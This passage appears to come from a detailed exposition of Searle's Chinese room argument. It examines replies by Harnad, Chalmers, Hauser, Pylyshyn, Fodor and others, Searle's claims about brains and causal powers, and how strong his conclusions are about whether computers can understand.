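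The two-level gate supports them up to a point, because its physics limits how an observer can read it. An observer can read it as AND or as OR, but not as "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Exclusive or gives 1 for two of the four pairs of inputs and 0 for the other two. The gate gives a high output for only one pair, so swapping the labels cannot produce exclusive or.

Searle could have accepted all of this. He said in the address that we might well discover a pattern of events in the brain that matches a program. For him, such a pattern is a computation only if somebody interprets it as one. Chalmers requires only the right pattern of causes. So they disagree partly about what to call "computation". The Chinese room argument of 1980 does not depend on who is right about that, so it is a mistake to give "computation is in the eye of the beholder" as its basis.

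### Harnad's restatement

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's 1980 paper. Harnad (2001), in *What's Wrong and Right About Searle's Chinese Room Argument?*, took the argument to have revealed a fatal flaw in computationalism, the theory that mental states are just computational states. His restatement relies on the fact that a computation is independent of its implementation. A program needs some physical system to run it, but the details of that system make no difference to which program it is. The argument then goes as follows:

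1. Suppose that understanding Chinese is just a matter of running the right program.
2. The physical details of whatever runs the program make no difference.
3. So everything that runs the program understands Chinese.
4. Searle runs the program and does not understand Chinese.
5. Therefore understanding Chinese is not just a matter of running the right program.

This version makes clear why Searle has to be in the room. Normally nobody can check whether another system has a mind by *being* that system, but Searle can do so here if only the program matters. Harnad calls this "Searle's periscope". (Critics who think that the understanding would belong to the whole system, and not to Searle, reject the fourth step.)

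The restatement also shows that the argument does not apply to hybrid systems, which combine computation with physical processes that are not computation. A camera, for example, turns light into electrical signals, which Searle cannot do by following rules for symbols. He could carry out the system's program, but he would then be only part of the system, and his failure to understand would not show that the whole system lacks understanding. The same is true of any system whose understanding depends partly on its physical properties, even if it does a great deal of computing.

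Harnad credited the argument with helping to prompt research on robots that act in the world and on the "symbol grounding" problem of how symbols could get their meanings through their connection to things. He noted that Searle himself thought neuroscience was the only right way to understand the mind. People can therefore accept the argument against computationalism and still try to build a machine that understands, with a computer as one of its parts.

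### Whether a running program is only syntax

A program is formal, but when a computer runs one, current flows, transistors switch, and each state of the machine causes the next. Critics have often objected that Searle's first axiom, "Computer programs are formal", is therefore not true of running programs.

*Searle's Chinese Box* (Hauser 1997) gives a careful version of this objection. Hauser distinguishes inert programs, such as one on a diskette, from running ones. Nobody thinks a diskette has a mind, so strong AI must be about running programs. But a program has the same syntax on the diskette as when it runs, just as "Ed ate" is the same sentence in two different typefaces. The difference between inert and running programs is therefore one of time and causation, not syntax. Hauser concludes that the first axiom is false of running programs, the only ones anyone supposed could think.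 Melnyk (1996) also attacks this axiom. He argues that it is true on one account of what programs are and what it is to run them, but that on another account the conclusion no longer follows in any obvious way.

Chalmers made the objection with a parody. In July 1990, on the Usenet discussion network, Chalmers (1990), in *Re: No more Chinese rooms, please?*, offered an argument about cakes:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
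2. Cakes are crumbly.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
4. Therefore implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is false, since people make cakes by following recipes. The mistake is to assume that what is true of a recipe, which is text, is also true of the *implemented* recipe, which is flour and eggs in an oven. Chalmers thought Searle had made the same mistake about programs and running programs. The cook corresponds to the software that turns a written program into something a particular machine can run.

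One weakness of the parody is that a recipe specifies flour and eggs, while a program, as Searle defines it, doesn't specify any materials. A comparable recipe would only specify mixing two parts of one thing with one part of another and heating the result. A person could follow it with sand and water and not get a cake, so implementing that recipe isn't sufficient for making one. The altered parody supports Searle, unless minds, unlike cakes, don't depend on their ingredients.

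The same Usenet post contains a more exact statement of the dispute, which avoids the confusion between programs and running programs. In slightly simplified form, the two sides hold:

- **Strong AI:** There is a program P such that every physical system that implements P is intelligent.
- **Searle:** For every program P, there is a physical system that implements P without producing intelligence.

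Both statements are about physical systems. Searle, too, usually spoke of "implementing" or "instantiating" a program, and his argument was about running programs, not ones stored on diskettes. So he can grant Hauser that running programs are physical processes and still ask whether running the same program is enough to give every system that runs it a mind.

### Searle's answer: the hardware

Searle allowed in 1980 that a program's formal properties have one causal power, which is to produce the next stage of the computation when the machine is running. Any other effect the machine has comes from its physical make-up, and he thought that some other machine could always run the same program without having that effect.

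In his *Scientific American* article, Searle noted that his own computers gave off heat, hummed and sometimes made crunching sounds, and he considered whether a computer could also give off consciousness. He found no logically compelling reason why it couldn't. He thought the idea was "out of the question" scientifically, but he said that the Chinese room argument was not supposed to refute it. Nor would it help strong AI if a computer did give off consciousness, because the consciousness would come from the physical features of the hardware, and according to strong AI these don't matter. Even someone who accepts the whole argument therefore cannot use it alone to show that a particular laptop isn't conscious.

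People explain what computers do by citing their programs, and Searle admitted in the 1990 address that this puzzled him. For example, pressing a key has a certain effect because the computer is running the text editor vi and not emacs. He answered that such explanations work because we know somebody programmed the machine. He compared them to saying that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*. He held that the pattern alone has no causal powers beyond those of the physical thing that has it.

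Chalmers thinks Searle overlooked a possibility between abstract symbols and particular materials, namely that a mind could depend on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts. This pattern is physically real, and all systems that implement the same sufficiently detailed program share it. Most properties depend on more than such a pattern. A stomach whose parts were replaced with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern would not digest food. But Chalmers argues that mental properties depend on the pattern alone, except those, such as knowledge, that also depend on the surroundings.

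Chalmers argues that replacing neurons with silicon chips that do the same job would not change someone's conscious experience. He starts by assuming that it could. Suppose a surgeon installs a silicon copy beside one of a person's neural circuits, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might then change her experience of red to an experience of blue. But the pattern of causes would be the same, so she would go on acting and reporting exactly as before, and Chalmers argues that she could not notice any change. He finds this absurd. A reader who thinks that experience could change without the person noticing will not be persuaded. Searle also dismissed the pattern of causes as a "formal shadow" of what the brain does.

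Still, the objection weakens Searle's argument. He called it a logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. That may be true if syntax means uninterpreted marks, but it is not a logical truth that a pattern of physical causes is insufficient for semantics. To argue for that, he needs the room to be a convincing case of a system that has the right pattern and does not understand. His critics also need to do more than point out that computers run on electricity, because a computer simulating a hurricane runs on electricity too and produces no wind.

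In his reply in The New York Review of Books, Maynard Smith asked what consciousness depends on if it doesn't matter whether the units are neurons or transistors, or how they are arranged. Searle had written in his letter that it depends on causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's, and that the brain processes that cause consciousness were still largely unknown.

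## Checking a claim about brains and living things

In 1990, Searle rejected the view, reported by some people, that the Chinese room argument shows that only brains, or only living things, can think. He wrote that biological systems like our brains are the only ones we know for a fact can think, but that we might find others elsewhere in the universe or even learn to build them. He regarded the issue as "up for grabs".

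Still, the report has some basis in Searle's writings. He said a lot about brains, and he used a premise about them to extend his 1990 derivation beyond its conclusion about programs.

### From "brains cause minds" to artificial brains

The first half of the derivation ends with the conclusion that programs are not sufficient for minds. In the second half, Searle added one axiom and drew three more conclusions:

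- **Axiom 4:** Brains cause minds.
- **Conclusion 2:** Any other system that can cause minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains.
- **Conclusion 3:** To produce mental phenomena, an artificial brain would need the specific causal powers that real brains have, and running a program would not be enough to provide them.
- **Conclusion 4:** Human brains do not produce mental phenomena solely by running a program.

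A thing's causal powers are what it can bring about. A stomach can digest pizza, for example, but a computer simulation of a stomach cannot. The relevant power here is the ability to produce mental states.

Axiom 4 is an empirical claim. Searle's example is thirst. The molecule angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and their firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. He wrote that, as far as anyone knows, neurons also cause every other mental event, including childhood memories and thoughts of mathematical theorems. Someone who doubts the axiom can reject the second half of the derivation and keep the first, which does not mention brains.

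Searle explained Conclusion 2 by comparing engines. To drive a car as fast as a gas engine does, an electric engine needs at least the same power output, but it doesn't need cylinders, spark plugs or combustion. Similarly, Searle said, we can't infer from his conclusion what mechanism another thinking system would use, or that only a biological system could think. A system made of "silicon, beer cans or whatever" would just need the relevant powers.

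Conclusion 3 combines this requirement with the earlier result about programs. Its wording is less careful, because it requires the brain's *specific* causal powers. An electric engine can match a gas engine's output without duplicating its specific power to burn gasoline. If "specific causal powers" means the power to produce mental states, Conclusion 3 follows from what came before. If it means the brain's particular chemistry, the conclusion doesn't follow, and it conflicts with what Searle had just said about mechanisms. The first reading is more charitable, but Searle's word "specific" gives some support to the second.

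Conclusion 4 is about people. Searle thought that brains do run programs, in his very broad sense of the term, but he denied that this is how they produce minds.

### Martians and silicon

The 1980 paper contains an earlier version of this reasoning. Searle wrote that he understands English because of the kind of organism he is and how its body is built, chemically and physically. He added that only something with the same causal powers could have that intentionality. But he allowed that other physical and chemical processes might produce exactly the same effects. Perhaps, he wrote, Martians also have intentionality, although their brains are made of different stuff. He compared this to whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, and called both questions empirical.

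Searle's Martian example shows that he did not restrict thought to brains like ours. But a Martian with a brain is presumably alive, so the example doesn't show that he allowed thought in things that aren't. His remarks about silicon do, because in 1980 and again in 1990 he left open whether it could do what the brain does. He therefore rejected both forms of the popular report.

Other passages tie intentionality more closely to biology. Searle wrote in 1980 that things like water pipes and stones are "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality, and that an English speaker is made of the right kind. At the end of the paper, he called intentionality a biological phenomenon, as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on the specific biochemistry of its origins, and added that nobody expects to get milk or sugar from a computer simulation. One of his replies to the commentators is harder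 to reconcile with the silicon passages. He said that to establish that thermostats have beliefs, we would have to establish, for example, that "by some miracle" they had nervous systems capable of supporting mental states.

The remark about the wrong kind of stuff is the easiest to explain. Searle says in the same sentence that only something with the brain's causal powers can have intentionality. He told the commentators he found it evident that water pipes and toilet paper lack those powers, but he called this "an empirical claim on my part". It is therefore a prediction about certain materials that he did not derive from the Chinese room.

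The comparison with lactation doesn't restrict thought to living things either. Searle used photosynthesis twice, once to suggest that the mind depends on chemistry and once to ask whether a different chemistry would work. The two uses are consistent, since a process can depend on its chemistry even if more than one chemistry would work. The psychologist Thomas Natsoulas, another of the 1980 commentators, took the comparison with milk and sugar to be about what causes mental processes, not about what they are.

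Searle's thermostat remark does sound as if a mind requires a nervous system. He may have meant it only as a vivid way to say "whatever has the right powers", but he did not say so there. Someone who read only that reply and the last page of the paper could reasonably conclude that he restricted minds to living things.

### Atomic bombs and dynamite

Searle called Conclusion 2 trivial. He had said the same of its 1980 version in the abstract of his original paper, and in his letter to The New York Review of Books he again wrote that it follows "trivially" from the fact that brains cause consciousness. Hauser thinks this hides an equivocation, a use of one phrase in two senses. He suspects that many people who take the Chinese room to show that computers don't think are relying on an argument like this:

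1. Anything that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's.
2. No existing computer has causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's.
3. Therefore no existing computer causes a mind.

If "equivalent" means equally able to cause minds, the first premise is trivially true, because it means only that whatever causes minds is able to cause them. But the second premise then means that no existing computer can cause a mind, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

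If "equivalent" instead means equivalent in every respect, the second premise is obviously true, but the first no longer follows from the fact that brains cause minds. Hauser's example is an atomic bomb, whose explosion causes death. Dynamite can also cause death, even though it does not have all the powers of an atomic bomb.

Hauser also considers a sense in between, suggested by the engine comparison, in which a thinking system must equal the brain in whatever respects matter for thinking. An engineer can work out a gas engine's horsepower from features such as displacement (the volume its pistons sweep) and compression ratio, but nobody knows which features of the brain play the same role for thinking. Even if they turned out to be chemical, he argues, that wouldn't show that a computer without that chemistry can't think. Electric motors have no displacement or compression ratio, yet they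 produce horsepower. The magnetic properties of the steel in a gas engine don't matter to its power, but an electric motor runs on electromagnetism. Computation might likewise be irrelevant to how brains produce thought and still be how computers produce it.

Hauser is right about the three-step argument, but it is less clear that Searle ever made it. Searle explicitly used Conclusion 2 in its trivial sense, and he chose an electric engine to show that the mechanism could be different. He does seem to need more than the trivial sense on one occasion. In 1990 he wrote, without argument, that it was scientifically "out of the question" that his own computers gave off consciousness. If his reason was that computers lack the brain's powers, he was assuming what he needed to show.

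Hauser's last suggestion, that computation might be how computers think, can be read in two ways. If he means that the physical process of electrical switching might produce thought in a computer, Searle can accept that. If he means that the computation itself might produce thought, then water pipes running the same program should think too. Searle denies this, but his reason is the first half of the derivation, which doesn't depend on the chemistry of the brain. Conclusion 2 therefore adds nothing to the case against strong AI, and a report of the argument can fairly leave it out.

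### Replacing neurons with chips

Critics objected to Searle's remarks about brains as soon as the paper appeared. Pylyshyn took him to hold that intentionality depends on specific material properties, so that a system not made of protoplasm (the living substance of cells), or of something essentially identical to it, would be extremely unlikely to have any. He imagined surgeons replacing more and more of your brain cells with integrated circuit chips, each programmed to give the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaced. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn argued, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Other people would still hear words, but to you they would be only noises that the circuits caused you to make.

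Pylyshyn also thought the comparison with lactation was poor. Milk is a substance defined by its physical and chemical properties, but nobody has shown that the ability to refer to things is defined that way. He asked whether Searle thought that the brain secretes intentionality, so that a chemist could test brain tissue for it. He also asked whether the right kind of stuff was supposed to be cells, protein molecules, or atoms of carbon and hydrogen. Pylyshyn said that whichever level Searle named, someone could simulate it with the wrong kind of stuff.

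Searle answered that he did not think of intentionality as a fluid. He described intentional states as states, processes and events that the brain causes and that exist in its structure. He said the chips could have intentionality if they had causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and he left that question to experiment, as he did with other materials. If strong AI were right, no experiment would be needed, because any chips with the right program would have intentionality.

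So Searle's view does not imply that the patient would gradually stop meaning what she says. She would go on meaning things as before if the chips duplicated the relevant powers of her neurons, but she might not if they reproduced only the neurons' inputs and outputs. Searle could not say which case applied because he could not say which powers are relevant, so Pylyshyn's question about the right level went unanswered.

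Another of Pylyshyn's objections is weaker. He pointed out that the man in the room is made of the right stuff and still does not understand Chinese, and inferred that the stuff cannot be what matters. But the right stuff can be necessary without being sufficient, just as a car needs fuel but may still fail to start with a full tank. Searle himself had said that the English speaker is the right kind of stuff and gains no understanding of Chinese by memorizing the program.

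The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a woman who speaks Chinese and whose neurons have a thin coating that stops them from firing. A demon who understands only English stimulates each neuron as if the others had fired. Haugeland argued that the woman still understands Chinese even though her neurons no longer have the right causal powers, while the demon has those powers and does not understand Chinese.

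Searle called the argument original, but replied that the woman's neurons still have the right powers and just need some help. He then gave perhaps his clearest account of the difference between simulation and duplication. If someone reproduces the causes at a low enough level, and does not merely describe them, the effects will follow. By this standard, something that is not a neuron can do part of a brain's work. But the woman still has her neurons, while Pylyshyn's patient eventually has none, so Searle's reply does not settle what would happen to that patient.

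### How anyone would find out

Searle repeatedly said that whether other materials can produce a mind is an empirical question. John Marshall, a neuropsychologist who also commented on the paper, asked how Searle would know that he had built a mind out of silicon. Marshall argued that Searle would need an abstract description of what silicon minds and human minds have in common, and that admitting this "gives the whole game away". If an abstract description is enough to pick out minds, perhaps the material doesn't matter.

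Marshall's conclusion does not quite follow. An abstract description might help people recognize minds without being what produces them. But he asked a good question. Searle had explained that people attribute mental states to apes and dogs because we can't make sense of their behavior otherwise, and because we can see that they have eyes, noses and skin and are made of similar stuff to us. Marshall found this unconvincing even for chimpanzees. A silicon machine would not be made of similar stuff, so we would have only its behavior to go on, and the Chinese room is supposed to show that behavior is not enough. Until somebody knows which properties of the brain produce minds, it is hard to say what experiment would settle the matter.

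Chalmers made a similar complaint in an exchange of letters with Searle about Searle's review of one of Chalmers's books. He wrote that the claim that brains cause consciousness is "simply a statement of the problem, not a solution", and that the real questions are why they do, by virtue of which properties, and according to what laws. This does not refute Axiom 4, which Chalmers could accept, but it does mean that the axiom is not enough to determine whether a particular machine has the properties needed for consciousness. If the relevant property is the pattern of causes and effects among the brain's parts, as Chalmers believes, then a silicon copy of the brain would have it too.

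### Fodor's alternative

The title of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1980 commentary, *Searle on what only brains can do*, attributes to Searle the restriction he denied. According to Searle's reply, Fodor accepted that running a program is not sufficient for intentionality, but thought that the right causal links between symbols and things in the world would be. On this view, a machine's symbols could be about hamburgers if hamburgers had affected the machine in the right way, even if the machine contained nothing like a brain.

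Searle replied by supposing that the Chinese symbol for egg foo yung has some causal connection to egg foo yung. The man in the room doesn't know about the connection, so he still can't tell what the symbol means. If the connection does teach him its meaning, then it has produced an understanding in him, which is more than the symbol plus its cause. Fodor said that we have yet to find the right kind of causal link, and Searle answered that the right kind is any that is sufficient to produce intentional content.

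This is true but unhelpful, like Conclusion 2. It also assumes that the link must change what the man knows, while Fodor could say that the link gives the symbols their meaning whether or not anyone inside is aware of it. (Putting the computer into a robot raises the same dispute.) But Searle answered Fodor by saying that any cause would be enough if it produced the right effect, not that only brains can have intentionality.

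This reflects a disagreement about where the causes of meaning lie. Searle thought that processes inside the brain are enough. When he sees a tree, light from it sets off a series of neural firings that ends in a visual experience, and the same firings could give him the same experience if no tree were there. He would then be hallucinating, but his experience would still be *of* a tree. This is why he requires, in his paper's abstract, "internal causal powers" equivalent to the brain's. Fodor and the philosopher Daniel Dennett both objected to this emphasis on internal causes. Fodor accepted Searle's conclusion about programs but rejected his account of what else a mind needs.

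### Biological naturalism

Searle called his wider theory of the mind "monist interactionism" in 1980 and later preferred the name "biological naturalism". According to this theory, brain processes cause mental states, and those states are themselves features of the brain, as real and as much a part of the natural world as digestion. Searle also held that consciousness exists only as somebody's experience, so a description from outside will always leave something out.

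The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a sympathetic reader can see the theory as an attempt to combine dualism, which insists on subjective experience, with the identity theory, which says that mental states are brain states. It adds that an unsympathetic reader can see the theory as waffling between the two.

A person can accept the Chinese room argument without accepting biological naturalism. Maxwell thought that Searle's main argument was compatible with several theories of mind and brain, including the kind Eccles held and the view that the brain causes mental events that have no effects of their own. A person can also accept biological naturalism and reject the argument, for example by holding that brains cause minds but that Searle's story about the man in the room proves nothing.

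Searle wrote that some commentators seemed to think he was using the causal powers of the brain "by themselves" as an argument against strong AI, which he called a misunderstanding. He argued that running a program does not guarantee that a system has those powers, and whether a given machine has them is a separate question.

The name "biological naturalism" probably encourages the mistake, because it sounds like the view that only biological things have minds. Searle claimed that the minds we know about are biological phenomena, which is compatible with there being non-biological minds. Similarly, pumping blood is a biological process in people, but an artificial heart can do it too. A fair report might read: "Searle held that anything with a mind must match the brain's power to produce one, and he left open what else could do that."

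### The name in 2025

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and he called this view a form of biological naturalism. Like Searle, he rejected the assumption that computation is enough, although he was writing about consciousness rather than understanding.

Seth claims more than Searle, who required only that a system match the brain's causal powers and did not say that it had to be alive. Seth argues for the extra claim separately, partly from how organisms regulate and maintain themselves, and does not treat it as already shown by the Chinese room. He thinks that conscious AI is unlikely along current lines of development, but that it becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or more like a living thing. His view of what people might one day build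 is therefore closer to Searle's than his emphasis on life suggests.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC in November 2025 that only biological beings can be conscious and that AI systems cannot be. In its report, CNBC attributed biological naturalism to the philosopher Searle and described it as the theory that consciousness depends on the processes of a living brain.

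Suleyman agrees with Searle that a simulation of an experience need not be an experience. But Searle left open whether a nonbiological system could think, and Suleyman rules it out by saying "only" and "cannot". CNBC's description has the same fault, because Searle thought that consciousness in people and animals occurs in "a living brain" but not that it could occur only there. Suleyman may still be right, but to prove it he would need to show that nothing without life can have the relevant causal powers, and neither the Chinese room argument nor Searle's biological naturalism shows that.

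## Checking how strong a claim is

Many reports of the Chinese room argument also use Suleyman's word "cannot", which is usually too strong. A report may say that running a program doesn't guarantee a mind, that a particular computer has no mind, or that no computer could ever have one. Searle argued for the first claim but sometimes wrote as if he had established more.

### Three conclusions

Logical notation makes the differences easier to see. Let R*x* mean that *x* runs a given program, C*x* that *x* is a computer, and M*x* that *x* has a mind, and let *c* be the computer on somebody's desk. The sign ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", ∀*x* means "for every *x*", and ∃*x* means "there is an *x* such that". □ means "necessarily" (in every possible situation), and ◇ means "possibly" (in at least one possible situation).

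| Conclusion | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | Running the program does not guarantee a mind | ¬□∀*x*(R*x* → M*x*) |
| Not this one | This computer has no mind | ¬M*c* |
| Not any | No computer could have a mind | ¬◇∃*x*(C*x* ∧ M*x*) |

We can also write "no guarantee" as ◇∃*x*(R*x* ∧ ¬M*x*), which means that something could run the program without having a mind. Searle claimed this about every program, however good.

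Owning a piano does not guarantee that a person can play it, and one owner who can't play is enough to show this. We can't infer from this one case that your neighbor can't play her piano, or that no piano owner could ever learn. If your neighbor does play well, though, owning a piano is not enough to explain it.

The stronger claims do imply the weaker ones. If no computer could have a mind, then the computer on the desk doesn't have one. If that computer has no mind and is running the program, then running the program does not guarantee a mind. This last claim is therefore the weakest of the three and the easiest to defend.

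In 1980, Searle described a case in which a program and understanding occur together. He supposed that "by some miracle" Chinese speakers turned out to realize Schank's program exactly, so they would both run the program and understand Chinese. This did not trouble him, because the same program could also run in English speakers or water pipes, neither of which would understand Chinese.

### The four points of 1990

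After deriving the conclusion that programs are not sufficient for minds, Searle listed four points about what he had and had not proved:

1. He had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think."
2. He had not tried to show that only biological systems like our brains can think.
3. Strong AI says that computers with the right programs *must* be thinking, not that they *might* be.
4. He had tried to refute strong AI in this sense, by showing that a program by itself is not constitutive of thinking.

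Searle denied that he had tried to prove computers can't think, but his only examples of computers that think were brains, which count as computers in his very broad sense of the word. His denial therefore doesn't help much with the question of whether a laptop can think.

The contrast between "might" and "must" also applies to laptops. Refuting strong AI means showing that a computer with the right program need not be thinking, which is different from showing that it can't be. Someone may suspect that a computer is thinking from its behavior without supposing that its program guarantees it. That person has not asserted strong AI, and Searle's argument does not refute the suspicion.

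His wording elsewhere in the article mostly fits this. He wrote that manipulating symbols is not enough to "guarantee" cognition, perception, understanding or thinking, and he used the same verb when he explained the last of his four points.

### Searle's stronger sentences

Readers who attribute a stronger conclusion to Searle can quote him, however. In the 1980 paper, he wrote that the programmed computer literally understands "exactly nothing". He said that he understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He described the computer's understanding as "zero", rather than partial like his understanding of German.

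In the 1990 article, Searle similarly asked, on behalf of puzzled readers, what differences between brains and computers enable the argument "to work against computers but not against brains". He also wrote that computers giving off consciousness is scientifically "out of the question".

In his closing paragraph, Searle discussed people who think that a computer might understand Chinese or think about numbers but could never fall in love or have a sense of humor. AI researchers complain that such people keep moving the goalposts, and Searle agreed. His own objection was that the computer "doesn't even get started", not that it makes some progress and then falls short.

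These sentences differ in strength. "Exactly nothing" amounts to "not this one", repeated for every programmed computer Searle had in mind. "Out of the question" comes close to "not any", but Searle did not present it as a result of the Chinese room argument. "Doesn't even get started" is harder to classify. It appears in a paragraph about simulation, so he may have meant only that printing "I love you, Suzy" is no step towards loving anyone. But he was writing about the computer, not the program, and he left out the "just by" he had insisted on earlier. It is also the article's next-to-last sentence, so readers are likely to remember it.

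Searle plainly believed that the computers he knew understood nothing, and a report can correctly say so. It would be a mistake to say that the Chinese room argument proves that they understood nothing.

The word "zero" is also open to question. Searle had said that understanding comes in degrees but that there are clear cases where it is absent. In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Damper (2004) asked why people had argued about the room for more than twenty years if it was a clear case. But people can argue for a long time about a clear case, so the length of the dispute proves little. Damper also recalled learning multiplication tables by rote as a child. The more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. He admitted that a schoolchild has a teacher's help, which the man in the room does not.

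Searle also came close to overstating what the argument shows about people. He wrote in 1980 that the example suggests that formal operations, by themselves, have "no interesting connection with understanding". But formal operations could contribute to understanding without being sufficient for it. Damper quotes Harnad as saying that the argument shows that cognition cannot be *all* computation, not that it cannot be computation *at all*, and that Searle seems to have drawn stronger conclusions than the argument warranted.

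### Hauser's three kinds of AI

Hauser blames much of the confusion on the term "strong AI". He separates three claims:

- **Possible AI:** Computers can think, or someday will.
- **Actual AI:** Some computers already think.
- **Essential AI:** Thinking is the right kind of computing, so whatever does that computing thinks, and whatever thinks does that computing.

Actual AI implies Possible AI, since whatever is happening is possible. Essential AI is a theory of what thinking is, and someone can reject it and still believe that computers think. Hauser thinks that even pocket calculators have some mental properties, such as calculating that 7 + 5 is 12. He bases this on how they behave, not on a theory that thinking is computing.

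Hauser argues that Searle used "strong AI" for more than one of these claims. Early in the 1980 paper, it is the view that an appropriately programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands. Hauser takes this to be a claim about what computers can do. Later in the paper, it is the view that running the right program is sufficient for intentionality and constitutive of it, which is much closer to Essential AI. According to Hauser, the double use tempts readers into this argument:

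1. Either strong AI is true or weak AI is true.
2. Strong AI is false, by the Chinese room argument.
3. Therefore weak AI is true, and computers merely simulate thinking.

The second step is about Essential AI, because the Chinese room argument is directed against it. But the first step leaves no third possibility only if "strong AI" means Actual AI, the claim that computers really think. With both meanings written out, the two steps are that computers either think or merely simulate thinking, and that thinking is not the same as computing. It does not follow that computers merely simulate thinking, because they might think even if thinking is something more than computing.

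Searle never stated this argument, and his definitions don't support its first step. Weak AI is only the view that computers are useful for studying the mind. A supporter of strong AI can agree with that, so the two views are not alternatives. "Merely simulate" is Hauser's gloss on weak AI, though Searle's wording encourages it. He introduced strong AI as the claim that the machine is "not only simulating a human ability" but also understanding, so a reader who learns that strong AI is false may well conclude that the machine only simulates.

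One reviewer of Hauser's paper objected that Searle had explicitly allowed for thinking machines. Hauser replied in a note that Searle had never retracted sentences such as the one about "exactly nothing". He also thought Searle's concessions were smaller than they looked, because they allowed only for the bare possibility of such a machine, not for any foreseeable way of building one. Hauser charged that Searle's wording invites readers to infer from the falsity of Essential AI that computers can't think, and that many do, though he did not claim that Searle made this inference himself. The passages above support his charge, but readers who make the inference go beyond the argument.

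The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also by Hauser, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the Chinese Room. It argues that computers seem to think, so if thinking is more than computing, we should conclude that computers have whatever else it takes. The argument depends on treating a computer's behavior as good evidence of thought, which Searle would not do once he knew about the program.

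### Whether the computer has anything the man lacks

To get from "no guarantee" to "not this one", Searle needs another premise, and the 1980 paper contains one. He wrote that Schank's computer "has nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing". The argument would be:

1. The man in the room runs the program and does not understand Chinese.
2. The computer has nothing relevant to understanding Chinese that the man lacks.
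3. Therefore the computer does not understand Chinese.

If both premises are true, so is the conclusion. But the story can't establish the second premise. The man follows the same rules as the computer, but he does not reproduce its electrical activity, so we can't infer from his failure to understand what that activity might do. Searle needs another reason to think this activity doesn't matter.

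Admirers of Schank's computer thought it understood stories because of its program, not because of anything special about its circuits. It is easy to believe that they had no other reason. Once the program is ruled out as a reason, there is a good case that nobody had given any reason to think the machine understood, and most people would go on to conclude that it didn't.

The computer may also be faster than the man in the room. Hauser argues that no human could do what the man does, because he would be too slow to keep up a conversation if he worked on paper and would make too many mistakes if he worked from memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dennett considers speed essential to intelligence, since a creature that works things out too slowly may not survive. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, compares the slow room to electromagnetic waves that oscillate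 too slowly for people to see as light.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, holding that a system can think even if it is extremely slow. The encyclopedia adds that if aliens processed information a thousand times faster than we do, this would not show that we don't understand our own languages. That seems right, and Searle also stipulated that the man becomes quick enough to pass for a native speaker. So speed alone is a weak reason to reject the premise, though it might matter more if the question were about intelligence.

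Supporting "not any" would require a much broader premise, namely that no computer, whatever its materials or design, could have anything relevant that the man lacks. Searle did not believe this, since he left open whether silicon could do what brains do.

Searle's 1999 version of the premise, which includes the phrase "*qua* computer", is easier to defend, but it supports only the conclusion that running the program is not enough by itself to make the computer understand Chinese.

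### When a program explains the behavior

Searle had another way to argue about particular machines. In 1980 he imagined a robot that behaves just like a person and has a brain-shaped computer in its head, programmed to match all the synapses of a human brain. He agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to think the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he wrote that we would stop thinking so if we could explain its behavior without assuming it had a mind, especially if we knew that it had a formal program.

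He then supposed that a man inside the robot receives symbols from its sensors and sends other symbols to its motors, following rules and knowing nothing about the robot. Searle said we would then regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy" and would no longer have any reason to attribute a mind to it, apart from the man's own.

Even if he was right, you can lose a reason to believe something without learning that it is false. If you see a wet street, you may infer that it has rained. If you then find out that a cleaning truck has just gone by, you lose that reason, but it may still have rained. Likewise, someone who learns about the robot's program may have less reason to think that it has a mind, but they haven't shown that it has none.

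Explaining a robot's behavior by its program also probably doesn't always remove the reason to attribute beliefs to it. Neurons presumably explain a great deal of what people do, and we still attribute beliefs to people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, argued that Searle's reasoning would apply equally to brains, which work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle could answer that people know from their own case that brains produce minds. This is a real difference, but it comes from what we know about brains, not from the robot having a program.

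Rey described a system that perceives, draws inferences, and makes decisions based on its goals. He thought that to explain its behavior, we would have to attribute to it the same mental states we attribute to a Chinese speaker. If so, an engineer could know the whole program and still need to mention the system's beliefs and desires to explain what it does. The AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt went further, arguing that it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a human does, because we can see exactly how the machine works.

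Searle was partly predicting how people would react, and the prediction may be wrong. The encyclopedia mentions a television episode, which Pinker had discussed, in which a man falls in love with his companion even though he knows from the start that she is an android. This fictional romance is not evidence that androids have minds, but it is a reminder that Searle needed to show that we would be right to abandon the assumption, not just that we would abandon it.

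### The argument in logical form

David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese Room, reconstructs the argument as two premises and a conclusion. He uses "computing system" to mean anything that can run a program, including a human being.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it *thereby* comes to understand Chinese.
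2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" matters because a native Chinese speaker who ran the program would understand Chinese, but not as a result of running it. The word "could" also matters, because the argument doesn't require anyone to have actually sat in such a room.

Cole then says the conclusion is that running a program "cannot endow the system with language understanding". This is stronger than his premises allow. They show that at least one possible system would not gain understanding by running the program, but not that this is true of every system. Adding "by itself" would bring the sentence closer to what the premises support.

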